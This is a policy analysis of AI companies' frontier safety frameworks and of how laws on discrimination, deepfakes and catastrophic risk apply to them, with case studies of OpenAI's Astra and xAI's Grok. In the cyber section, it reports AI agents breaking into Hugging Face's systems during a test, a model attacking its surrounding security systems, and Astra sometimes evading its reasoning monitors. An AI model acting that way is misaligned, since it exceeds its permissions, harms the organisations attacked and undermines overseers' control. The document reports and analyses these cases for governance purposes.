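Companies disagree about whether manipulation is severe enough to track. In its first framework, from 2023, OpenAI tracked four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. It removed persuasion in April 2025.

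OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

1. It is plausible, meaning that someone can describe how the capability would lead to severe harm.
2. It is measurable.
3. It is severe. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
4. It is "net new", meaning that people could not have caused the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021.
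5. The harm is immediate, or nobody can feasibly put it right.

The company said that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and that many of them need society-wide solutions. It did not specify which criteria they fail. The third is a likely one, since a campaign of lies that swung an election could do enormous damage without causing deaths or losses that anyone could count. The fourth and fifth are also hard to meet, because governments and parties were running influence campaigns long before 2021 and opinions usually change slowly.

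OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) leaves persuasion to the company's rules for how its models should behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations. These measures may well do more good than a laboratory test of persuasiveness, but they mostly deal with people who misuse a released model. No finding about persuasion can now trigger the framework's stop condition.

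Some critics singled out the removal of persuasion, according to Fortune (2025), although others praised the new framework for its clearer categories. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi complained that OpenAI had downgraded or excluded key areas of risk. OpenAI argues that it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get enough attention, which is much the same as the argument for keeping any list of stop conditions short.

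Discrimination falls even further short of the criteria than persuasion does. If a wrongly rejected job applicant loses $2,000 on average, it would take 100 million wrongful rejections to cause $200 billion in damage. Even then, employers discriminated before 2021, so the harm would not be entirely new, and a developer can usually correct a biased model. A company that applies these criteria consistently will almost never track bias, however much it cares about the problem.

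### Why Google added manipulation

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its framework. A model reaches the new threshold if someone could misuse it to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably result in harm "at severe scale". In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) described the addition as a way to apply the company's research on how generative AI manipulates people, and as part of a wider effort to identify severe risks.

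Google still calls its manipulation threshold exploratory and recommends fairly modest protection for the weights of a model that reaches it, reasoning that the harm would develop more slowly and that society can defend itself. One might give similar reasons for excluding manipulation under OpenAI's criteria. The two companies seem to disagree more about the purpose of a framework than about the danger. OpenAI reserves its framework for sudden or irreparable harms, while Google includes a slower one and adjusts the safeguards.

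Google also introduced a programme of tests with the threshold. When asked what the company was doing about the risk, a representative mentioned new evaluations with human participants (Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Six months later, King's *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (2026) described nine studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India.

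Researchers first recorded what participants thought about a subject. They then randomly assigned each person to a comparison group without AI or to a conversation with a model, which in some cases had explicit instructions to manipulate. Afterwards they measured whether the person's views and choices had changed. Some participants made simulated investments, and others chose between dietary supplements. The researchers also counted how often the models used manipulative tactics, to distinguish models that rarely use them from models that use them without success.

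The models were least effective on health, and success on one subject did not predict success on another, so Google tested particular high-stakes subjects separately. A company could do the same for bias, since a model that is fair in hiring may still be biased in lending.

King warns that behaviour in these studies may not predict behaviour outside them. Google's threshold also depends on what counts as severe harm, which studies of investments or supplements cannot determine.

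Manipulation has since reappeared in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company wrote to meet new rules in California and the European Union. The framework defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour and mentions influence operations and election interference. It sets risk tiers for cyberattacks and biological weapons, but not for manipulation. OpenAI considers its approach to manipulation to be at an early stage and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. OpenAI (2026) published this document in May but kept the Preparedness Framework, which still omits persuasion, as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

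### OpenAI's cyber threshold in practice

OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra reached a threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework in 2026. The framework sets two levels for each capability it tracks. A model that reaches "High" must have safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development.

A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks that exploit them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal.

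OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gave the first public warning on 7 August. After several days of tests, the company could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold. By 1 September it had decided that Astra did, and it described the evidence in *Path to Astra* (2026).

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can write attacks that use known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that researchers had disclosed more recently. These flaws were in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this version than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered two further flaws that nobody had known about.

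Experts then examined Astra's work on a browser and an operating system. In the browser, it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that took effect when someone opened a file. In the operating system, it found a way for an ordinary user to gain full control of the machine. This is strong evidence for the first condition, because the model found new weaknesses in well-protected software.

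The threshold called for safeguards against criminals using Astra and against Astra attacking something without permission. The second danger had become less hypothetical earlier in the summer, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though Astra was not involved.

To guard against criminal use, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more dangerous requests and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber abilities. In tests with prompts designed to bypass restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Other systems check conversations for requests that the model should have refused. OpenAI accepted that the limits would also prevent some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

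To deal with unauthorised attacks, OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly and monitored the model's reasoning and actions. It also ran a test based on the Hugging Face incident, giving models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol attacked them in 56% of tests when OpenAI removed its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

These measures delayed the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused one type of training for its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI restarted that run ten days later and released Astra on 3 September. The company attributed the slowdown to both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra, so the threshold was not the only cause.

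Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If they do not, the group can recommend stronger safeguards or different conditions for release. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. The framework requires the company to set a standard for how well each safeguard must work, but OpenAI did not say in its announcement how low a refusal rate would have stopped the release.

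The 2025 framework has a blunter rule for Critical models: OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, had pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified them. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some work on Astra and continued some on a smaller scale under stricter controls. Whether this counts as halting development depends on how one reads the rule, and on whether the rule applied before OpenAI, which made the judgement itself, was sure that Astra was Critical.

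Even so, the threshold led OpenAI to slow an expensive project, restrict a product and publish evidence of its own model's dangers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade monitors when testers asked it to.

### Bias at the same company

OpenAI has no comparable procedure for bias. Its Preparedness Framework mentions "preventing bias in our products" only as a subject the company continues to study. The framework sets no limit on how biased a model may be, and it does not require the Safety Advisory Group to decide whether safeguards against bias are good enough.

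The safety overview for Astra lists what OpenAI considered the seven most important points about the model's release. None is about bias, but the list includes other present harms. One point covers requests for help with fraud, and another covers safer behaviour with users under 18. A longer system card (the full safety report on a model) accompanied the overview, so the seven points don't cover everything OpenAI tested.

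If OpenAI had found serious bias in Astra just before release, it would have had good commercial and legal reasons to delay the model, but its framework would not have required it to.

### What company discretion does to comparison

Two companies can follow the Seoul method and still cover different harms. Google and Microsoft both set thresholds and conditions for halting, but only Google has a threshold for manipulation. If both released a model that was extremely good at manipulating voters, Google would have to assess it under its framework, while Microsoft would have to do so only if the model also crossed one of Microsoft's thresholds.

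Some of this variety is useful. A company that makes small models for banks has little reason to copy the list of a company that trains the most capable ones. Google's experiments on manipulation also came from a choice the Seoul text did not require, and Google published the materials so that other researchers could repeat them. A fixed list from 2024 might have discouraged such work.

Companies that cover the same harm may set very different standards. For biology and chemistry, xAI requires a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on an internal test. This measures how often the model refuses, whereas most companies' thresholds describe what a model can do. One of xAI's limits for loss of control is that a model must be dishonest less than half the time on a test that pressures it to lie. Both limits are clear, but the second is very lenient.

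The companies also measure added risk against different baselines. OpenAI measures how much a model helps a would-be weapon-maker beyond the tools of 2021. Amazon measures help beyond what is publicly available, which could be read to include other companies' models. Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of success with the tools of 2021, 8% with a rival's public model and 10% with a new model. The new model adds nine percentage points by OpenAI's method but only two by this reading of Amazon's. As public models improve, a company can more easily stay under a threshold like Amazon's without making anything safer.

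Rivals can also affect what a company does once its model reaches a threshold. When Google judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider whether similar models are already public with weaker safeguards, since its own model would then add less danger. OpenAI may lower its requirements in a similar situation, but it must announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and conclude that overall risk will not meaningfully increase.

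The Michael Dukakis Institute, which campaigns for a public register of dangerous AI capabilities, praised OpenAI's openness about Astra but objected that OpenAI sets the scale and the "Critical" threshold and does the assessment itself. Nobody outside the company can tell whether a model OpenAI rates "Critical" would cross Google's equivalent threshold. Comparing companies on discrimination is even harder, because Cohere lists the harm without a threshold and most of its competitors do not list it.

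## Whether other rules took up the harms the Seoul text left out

British officials defended the narrow agenda at Bletchley by saying they were leaving bias and other societal risks to existing international processes and national policies. The same defence works for the Seoul text only if someone else took up the harms it left out. By December 2026, several new laws dealt with sexual deepfakes, and some of them applied directly to AI companies. Protection against discrimination still came mainly from older laws, which the US federal government was weakening. New laws also imposed duties concerning AI-aided biological weapons, a risk most companies already tracked voluntarily.

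The table applies the four questions about accountability to these three harms, using the main rules in Britain, the EU and the United States.

| | Discrimination | Sexual deepfakes | AI-aided biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers? | Mostly employers, lenders and others who use AI | People who make or share the images, online platforms and, in the EU, AI providers | Developers of the most capable models |
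| To whom? | Courts and equality agencies | Courts, prosecutors and online safety regulators | The European Commission and California's attorney general |
| For what? | Unlawful decisions about people | Making or spreading the images, or offering AI without adequate safeguards | Assessing the risk, and publishing and following a safety framework |
| With what consequence? | Damages and court orders | Criminal penalties and large fines | Fines |

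If a letting agency's software marks down applicants with African names, the agency will usually be held responsible, and the developer that trained the model may never learn of the case. When the harm involves weapons, the new laws apply directly to the developer.

### Pledges on single harms

AI companies made some separate promises about present harms in 2024. At the Munich Security Conference that February, twenty technology companies signed an accord against deceptive AI content in the year's elections. It covers realistic fakes of candidates and officials, and false information about how to vote. The companies promised to try to detect this content and respond appropriately, which is weaker than promising to remove it.

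In April, the child-protection group Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human organised a pledge on child sexual abuse material. Ten companies promised to keep such material out of their training data, test whether their models could produce it, and release models only after evaluating them for child safety.

In September, the White House announced a pledge on image-based sexual abuse that covers adults as well as children. Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to test their models repeatedly for this harm and to remove nude images from training data "when appropriate". Common Crawl, which collects web pages that developers use for training, joined only the commitment to source data responsibly.

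| Pledge | Harm it names | Original Seoul signatories that joined |
|---|---|---|
| Munich accord, February 2024 | Deceptive election content | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Thorn pledge, April 2024 | Child sexual abuse material | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI |
| White House pledge, September 2024 | Image-based sexual abuse | Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, OpenAI |

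These pledges give companies more specific tasks than a general text does. Unlike a promise to research societal risks, a promise to keep abuse images out of training data gives an engineer something definite to do. But half of the sixteen companies that made the Seoul commitments, including xAI, joined neither of the pledges on sexual images. None of the three pledges covers discrimination.

Later general pledges did not cover the harms the Seoul text left out. Developers made two commitments in New Delhi in February 2026. One concerns data on how people use AI, to help governments plan for changes in jobs and skills, and the other concerns tests of how well models work in different languages and cultures. The second is relevant to fairness, because a model that works badly in Tamil treats Tamil speakers worse, but it does not commit developers to test for racial or sexual discrimination.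 According to The Next Web, the Paris Call of November 2026 promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but sets no common risk limits.

### Coverage in about 1,000 governance documents

Pledges are a small part of AI governance. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has classified more than 1,000 laws, proposals, standards and other documents by the risks they cover, using a 23 March 2026 snapshot of the AGORA database.

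A language model classified the documents. According to CSET, the Georgetown University centre that runs AGORA, researchers in the pilot compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to process more than 950.

| Five most covered risks | Five least covered risks |
|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems and attacks on them | AI welfare and rights |
| Failures of governance | Risks from several AI agents interacting |
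| Lack of capability or robustness | Loss of economic and cultural value in human work |
| Loss of privacy | Concentration of power |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

Privacy, which the Seoul text omits, is among the most covered risks, so the division of labour seems to have worked for privacy, at least on paper. Environmental harm is among the least covered, and the 2023 texts also did little more than mention it. Discrimination and weapons are on neither the most-covered nor the least-covered list.

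The count has serious limits as a test of the British defence. Most of the documents come from the United States, mainly from the federal level, and many are only proposals. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also warns that its model tends to count a document as covering a risk merely because the document uses the language of governance. A bill that mentions privacy would count as coverage even if it never passed.

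### Discrimination in European rules

The British scope paper for Bletchley named the Council of Europe as one of the bodies already working on societal risks. In September 2024, the Council opened a treaty on AI for signature, and Britain, the EU and the United States signed on the first day. The treaty requires governments to respect equality and the prohibition of discrimination throughout an AI system's life. Because it binds governments and leaves them considerable freedom in how they deal with private companies, a rejected job applicant cannot use it directly against a developer.

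The EU's AI Act is much more specific. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Independent experts drafted a code of practice for these duties, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties are law. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that breach them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

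Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The experts' first draft, from November 2024, also listed large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, they had moved it to a separate list of risks for companies to consider. The final version requires signatories to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks. A company may decide that discrimination is one of these, but it no longer starts by assuming so.

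The AI Act's definition of systemic risk partly supports the experts. It covers risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, and discrimination is not, since a crude scoring program can discriminate too. But the definition also includes negative effects on fundamental rights that can spread at scale. Bias in a model that thousands of employers use seems to fit that description, so the first draft followed the law at least as closely as the last.

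The AI Act deals with discrimination mainly through separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit. Providers must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and design systems that people can oversee. These rules apply whether or not a model is at the frontier, which addresses one of the critics' main complaints about the Seoul text.

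Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them. Digital Watch's *European Parliament backs AI Act simplification and nudifier app ban* reports that members voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, for a package that changed the dates. It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in other products.

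That package also banned AI "nudification", the creation of fake nude images of real people, from 2 December 2026. The same law therefore added a rule on one present harm while delaying the rules on another by more than a year. During the delay, ordinary European equality law still applies to a biased employer, but it does not require the software's maker to check for bias beforehand.

### Discrimination in American and Canadian law

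Since the Seoul summit, other rules in the United States have become less reliable at covering the harms the Seoul text left out. Title VII still applies, but federal agencies are pulling back from cases about unequal results. Some states have their own laws. According to AI Law Tracker, an Illinois law on AI in employment took effect on 1 January 2026.

Colorado went furthest and then changed course. A law it passed in 2024 covered "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from the use of AI. PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* explains how it would have worked:

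1. A system counted as high-risk if it was a "substantial factor" in an important decision, for example about a job, a loan, health care or housing.
2. The developer had to take reasonable care to prevent the system from discriminating.
3. The developer also had to tell its customers, the public and the state attorney general how it tested for bias and reduced it.
4. Each violation could cost $20,000.

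This would have answered all four accountability questions, and it placed the duty on both developers and the organisations that use their systems. It was close to a binding version of what the White House signatories had promised about bias.

The law, one of the few that would have made developers responsible for bias, never took effect in that form. On 9 April 2026, xAI, which had joined the Seoul commitments, asked a federal court to block it. The company argued that Colorado was trying to build "the State's preferred views" into AI systems, according to Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (2026). xAI also told the court that its chatbot, Grok, counted as high-risk.

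Colorado repealed the law on 14 May and replaced it with another. Companies must follow the new law from January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new law as focusing more on the outcomes of automated decisions than on the technology. Its requirements include meaningful human review.

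Colorado's attorney general has said that his office will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, complained that this promise would not bind him later (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). A rejected applicant might instead complain that it gives too little attention to unintentional bias, which is the most common kind in AI. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was suspended because of xAI's lawsuit.

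Federal pressure on the states continued after the repeal. In July, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that a federal proposal had singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already dropped.

Canada's voluntary code was meant to apply until regulations took effect under the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the Government of Canada expected to cover similar issues for general-purpose systems. The bill would have required organisations responsible for high-impact AI to reduce the risk of harm and biased output. The bill died in January 2025, so no statute enforces the code's promise to test for bias before release, though Canadians can still bring ordinary discrimination complaints.

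### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

Legislators turned much of the Seoul method into law. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, including their thresholds. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to a state agency, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

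SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in two parts. A frontier model must contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of these kinds of conduct:

- The model gives expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
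- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

Large-scale discrimination cannot meet this definition, however much money people lose. If a biased model caused 10 million applicants to lose $200 each, the total would be $2 billion. But the losses would be wages rather than property, they would come from millions of separate decisions, and bias is not on the list of conduct. The law leaves out large numbers of sexual deepfakes for similar reasons.

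New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. The bill legislators first passed used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold for human harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul brought the act much closer to California's law, including in its definition of catastrophic risk.

Neither law sets the thresholds. A Californian developer still decides how much help with a pathogen is too much, as it did under the Seoul commitments, but a public official can now take the company to court if it fails to publish a framework or ignores the one it has published. Voluntary promises about weapons are therefore subject to outside enforcement, which never happened with promises about bias.

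### The British and American institutes

The British government also changed what its own AI specialists work on. It founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit. In February 2025 it renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

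The new remit did include some present harms. The announcement created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on subjects such as fraud and AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The British government therefore kept the current harms that involve criminals but dropped the one that mostly comes from ordinary use.

The US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Three months earlier, *Wired* had reported that new instructions to the institute's research partners removed references to AI fairness and asked the partners to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". That phrase generally refers to a model's political slant, which is largely separate from discrimination such as rejecting qualified tenants.

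An institute's remit does not have the force of law, and neither institute could have punished a company for bias. But both employ people who can test models before release, which most outside researchers cannot do.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

The best test of how these rules work together came in early 2026, from a company that had signed very little. xAI had joined the Seoul commitments and, in 2025, the safety chapter of the EU code of practice. It had not signed the White House commitments, the Thorn pledge or the September 2024 pledge on sexual images. The social network X, which belongs to the same group, had joined the Munich accord, but that concerned elections. (xAI has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence.)

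Grok's image editing became available to all users in December 2025. People on X could take a photograph from someone else's post, ask Grok to undress the person in it, and publish the result there. Researchers and journalists counted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

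Nothing in the Seoul text clearly required xAI to prevent the fake nudes. None of the thresholds in xAI's safety framework concerned sexual images, so fake nudes could not trigger the promise to stop. Labelling the pictures as AI-made would not have helped the victims. The Thorn pledge would have been directly relevant, since its signatories promise to assess models for child safety before releasing them.

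Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines quickly blocked Grok (Digital Watch's *Musk’s X under EU Commission scrutiny over Grok sexualised images*). Malaysia and the Philippines restored access after xAI said it had added safeguards. The blocks lasted only weeks and seem to have been the quickest consequence anyone imposed, as formal investigations have taken much longer.

| Authority | Law | What it is examining or alleging | Position in early December 2026 |
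|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator | Online Safety Act | Whether X assessed the risk and removed illegal images | Open, with a narrower scope since October |
| Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's privacy regulator | Data protection law | Whether X and xAI used personal data lawfully and built in safeguards | Investigation opened in February |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok | Open |
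| Attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon | State consumer protection law | Whether the companies misled people about safeguards | Lawsuits filed on 23 November |

British law treated a fake nude differently depending on where someone made it. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with one another, search services and publishers of pornography. Ofcom could examine how X handled a fake nude that Grok posted there, but it could not investigate the creation of the same picture in the separate Grok app. For the app, Ofcom could only consider whether it kept children away from pornography.

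British law treated the people giving the instructions differently. It was already a crime to share an intimate image without consent, even one made by AI, and from 6 February 2026 it was also a crime to create or request one. These laws make individual users strongly accountable, but the police would have to find them one at a time, whereas xAI could have changed one product.

Ofcom has continued to investigate X. It audited Grok's behaviour in February and March, and in October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned platforms in general that they had only weeks to introduce measures against intimate images and deepfakes.

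The EU's Digital Services Act seemed better suited to the problem. It requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the systemic risks of their services, and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission announced a case on 26 January in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* explains that X's €120 million fine the previous month was for other breaches, including deceptive design.

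X had published three annual risk reports under that law, and Vergnolle found that none of them mentioned Grok as a risk. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as "low risk". She argues that Grok was either part of X or so closely related to it that the company had to include it. If she is right, X broke a binding rule by defining the scope of its own assessment too narrowly. A company could do much the same under the Seoul commitments without breaking any rule.

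Ten months after these investigations began, neither Ofcom nor the Commission appears to have announced a penalty over the images. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such material was still on the platform. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new ban when it had not yet enforced its existing law.

The EU's ban on nudification closes one gap because it applies to the AI system itself. Providers may not offer a system in the EU without adequate technical safeguards against nudified images, which could include safe prompt design or detection of abuse (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). This duty is the same for the provider of a small nudification app as for a frontier developer. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to *EU Bans AI 'Nudify'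 Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026).

*EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU the day after the ban began. One day is too short to judge a law, but many such sites have anonymous owners outside the EU, and fines do little to deter owners whom regulators cannot find.

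### When a broken promise is deception

Virginia and Oregon are using a different kind of law, under which a company's own public statements can be used against it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the national ban on deceptive business practices, set out the usual test for deception in 1983. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who interpret it reasonably and if it is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

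A voluntary promise can meet this test. No law had obliged Facebook to tell users that they could keep their information private, but in 2011 the FTC accused it of deceiving them by saying so and then repeatedly making the information public. Facebook settled and accepted a binding order. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

The wording matters because a court has to decide whether a statement was false. The examples below simplify promises that AI companies have made or might make.

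| Promise | How someone could show that it was false |
|---|---|
| "We will prioritise research on societal risks" | With difficulty, because almost any research budget could count |
| "We will publish a report on each major new model that discusses bias" | By looking for the reports |
| "Our image editor refuses to undress real people" | By testing the editor and reading the company's records |

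The first is close to the Seoul wording and the second to the White House wording. A company's refusal to name a harm therefore has a legal as well as a political effect, because an attorney general has fewer claims to disprove.

The states' case against Grok's makers relies mostly on statements of the third kind. In January, X announced changes meant to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. According to the lawsuit, people could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website, which would make the announcement misleading (Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Virginia also objects that restricting image tools to paying users "simply made that generation profitable".

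xAI replies that it tightened its protections promptly after "bad actors" found ways to misuse Grok, and that it works with the police. Its lawyers could also argue that no reasonable person expected strict limits, because xAI had marketed Grok as willing to answer "spicy" questions that other systems reject. That argument is weaker against people who had posted a photograph on X but never used Grok.

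Oregon relies on the companies' statements, but it also argues that offering Grok's image generator without adequate safeguards was an unlawful practice (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). If a court accepts this argument, a company could be liable even if it had promised nothing. No court has yet ruled on either state's lawsuit.

The size of any penalty depends on how the court counts violations. Virginia is asking for $2,500 per willful violation. That is a trivial sum for such a company if one misleading announcement counts as one violation, but the total would be $250 million if the court counted each of 100,000 misled people separately. Oregon allows up to $25,000 per violation and wants the court to count each false statement, omission or unfair tactic separately.

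Other states have brought similar cases about children and chatbots. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 under the state's law on deceptive and unfair practices (Washington Examiner, *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*, 2026). In November, Oregon announced a $2.035 billion action against OpenAI, accusing it of lying to parents about safety (Duncan, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*, 2026).

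Deception law works less well against discrimination. An applicant rejected by a letting agency's software has usually not read or relied on the developer's promises. If the developer advertised the model as tested for bias, the agency may have relied on that claim and been misled. But the agency has little reason to complain about a tool that saves it money and harms only the people it turns away.

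For catastrophic risks, California has removed much of this difficulty. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about those risks, and about whether a large developer is following its published framework. The attorney general does not need to find a consumer who relied on the statement. The law exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.

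SB 53 also addresses a bad incentive that deception law creates. A company that can be sued only over its promises is safest making few and keeping them vague. Large developers in California cannot do that for catastrophic risk, because SB 53 requires them to publish a framework. A developer that expects lawsuits over bias can still protect itself by deleting its promises about bias.
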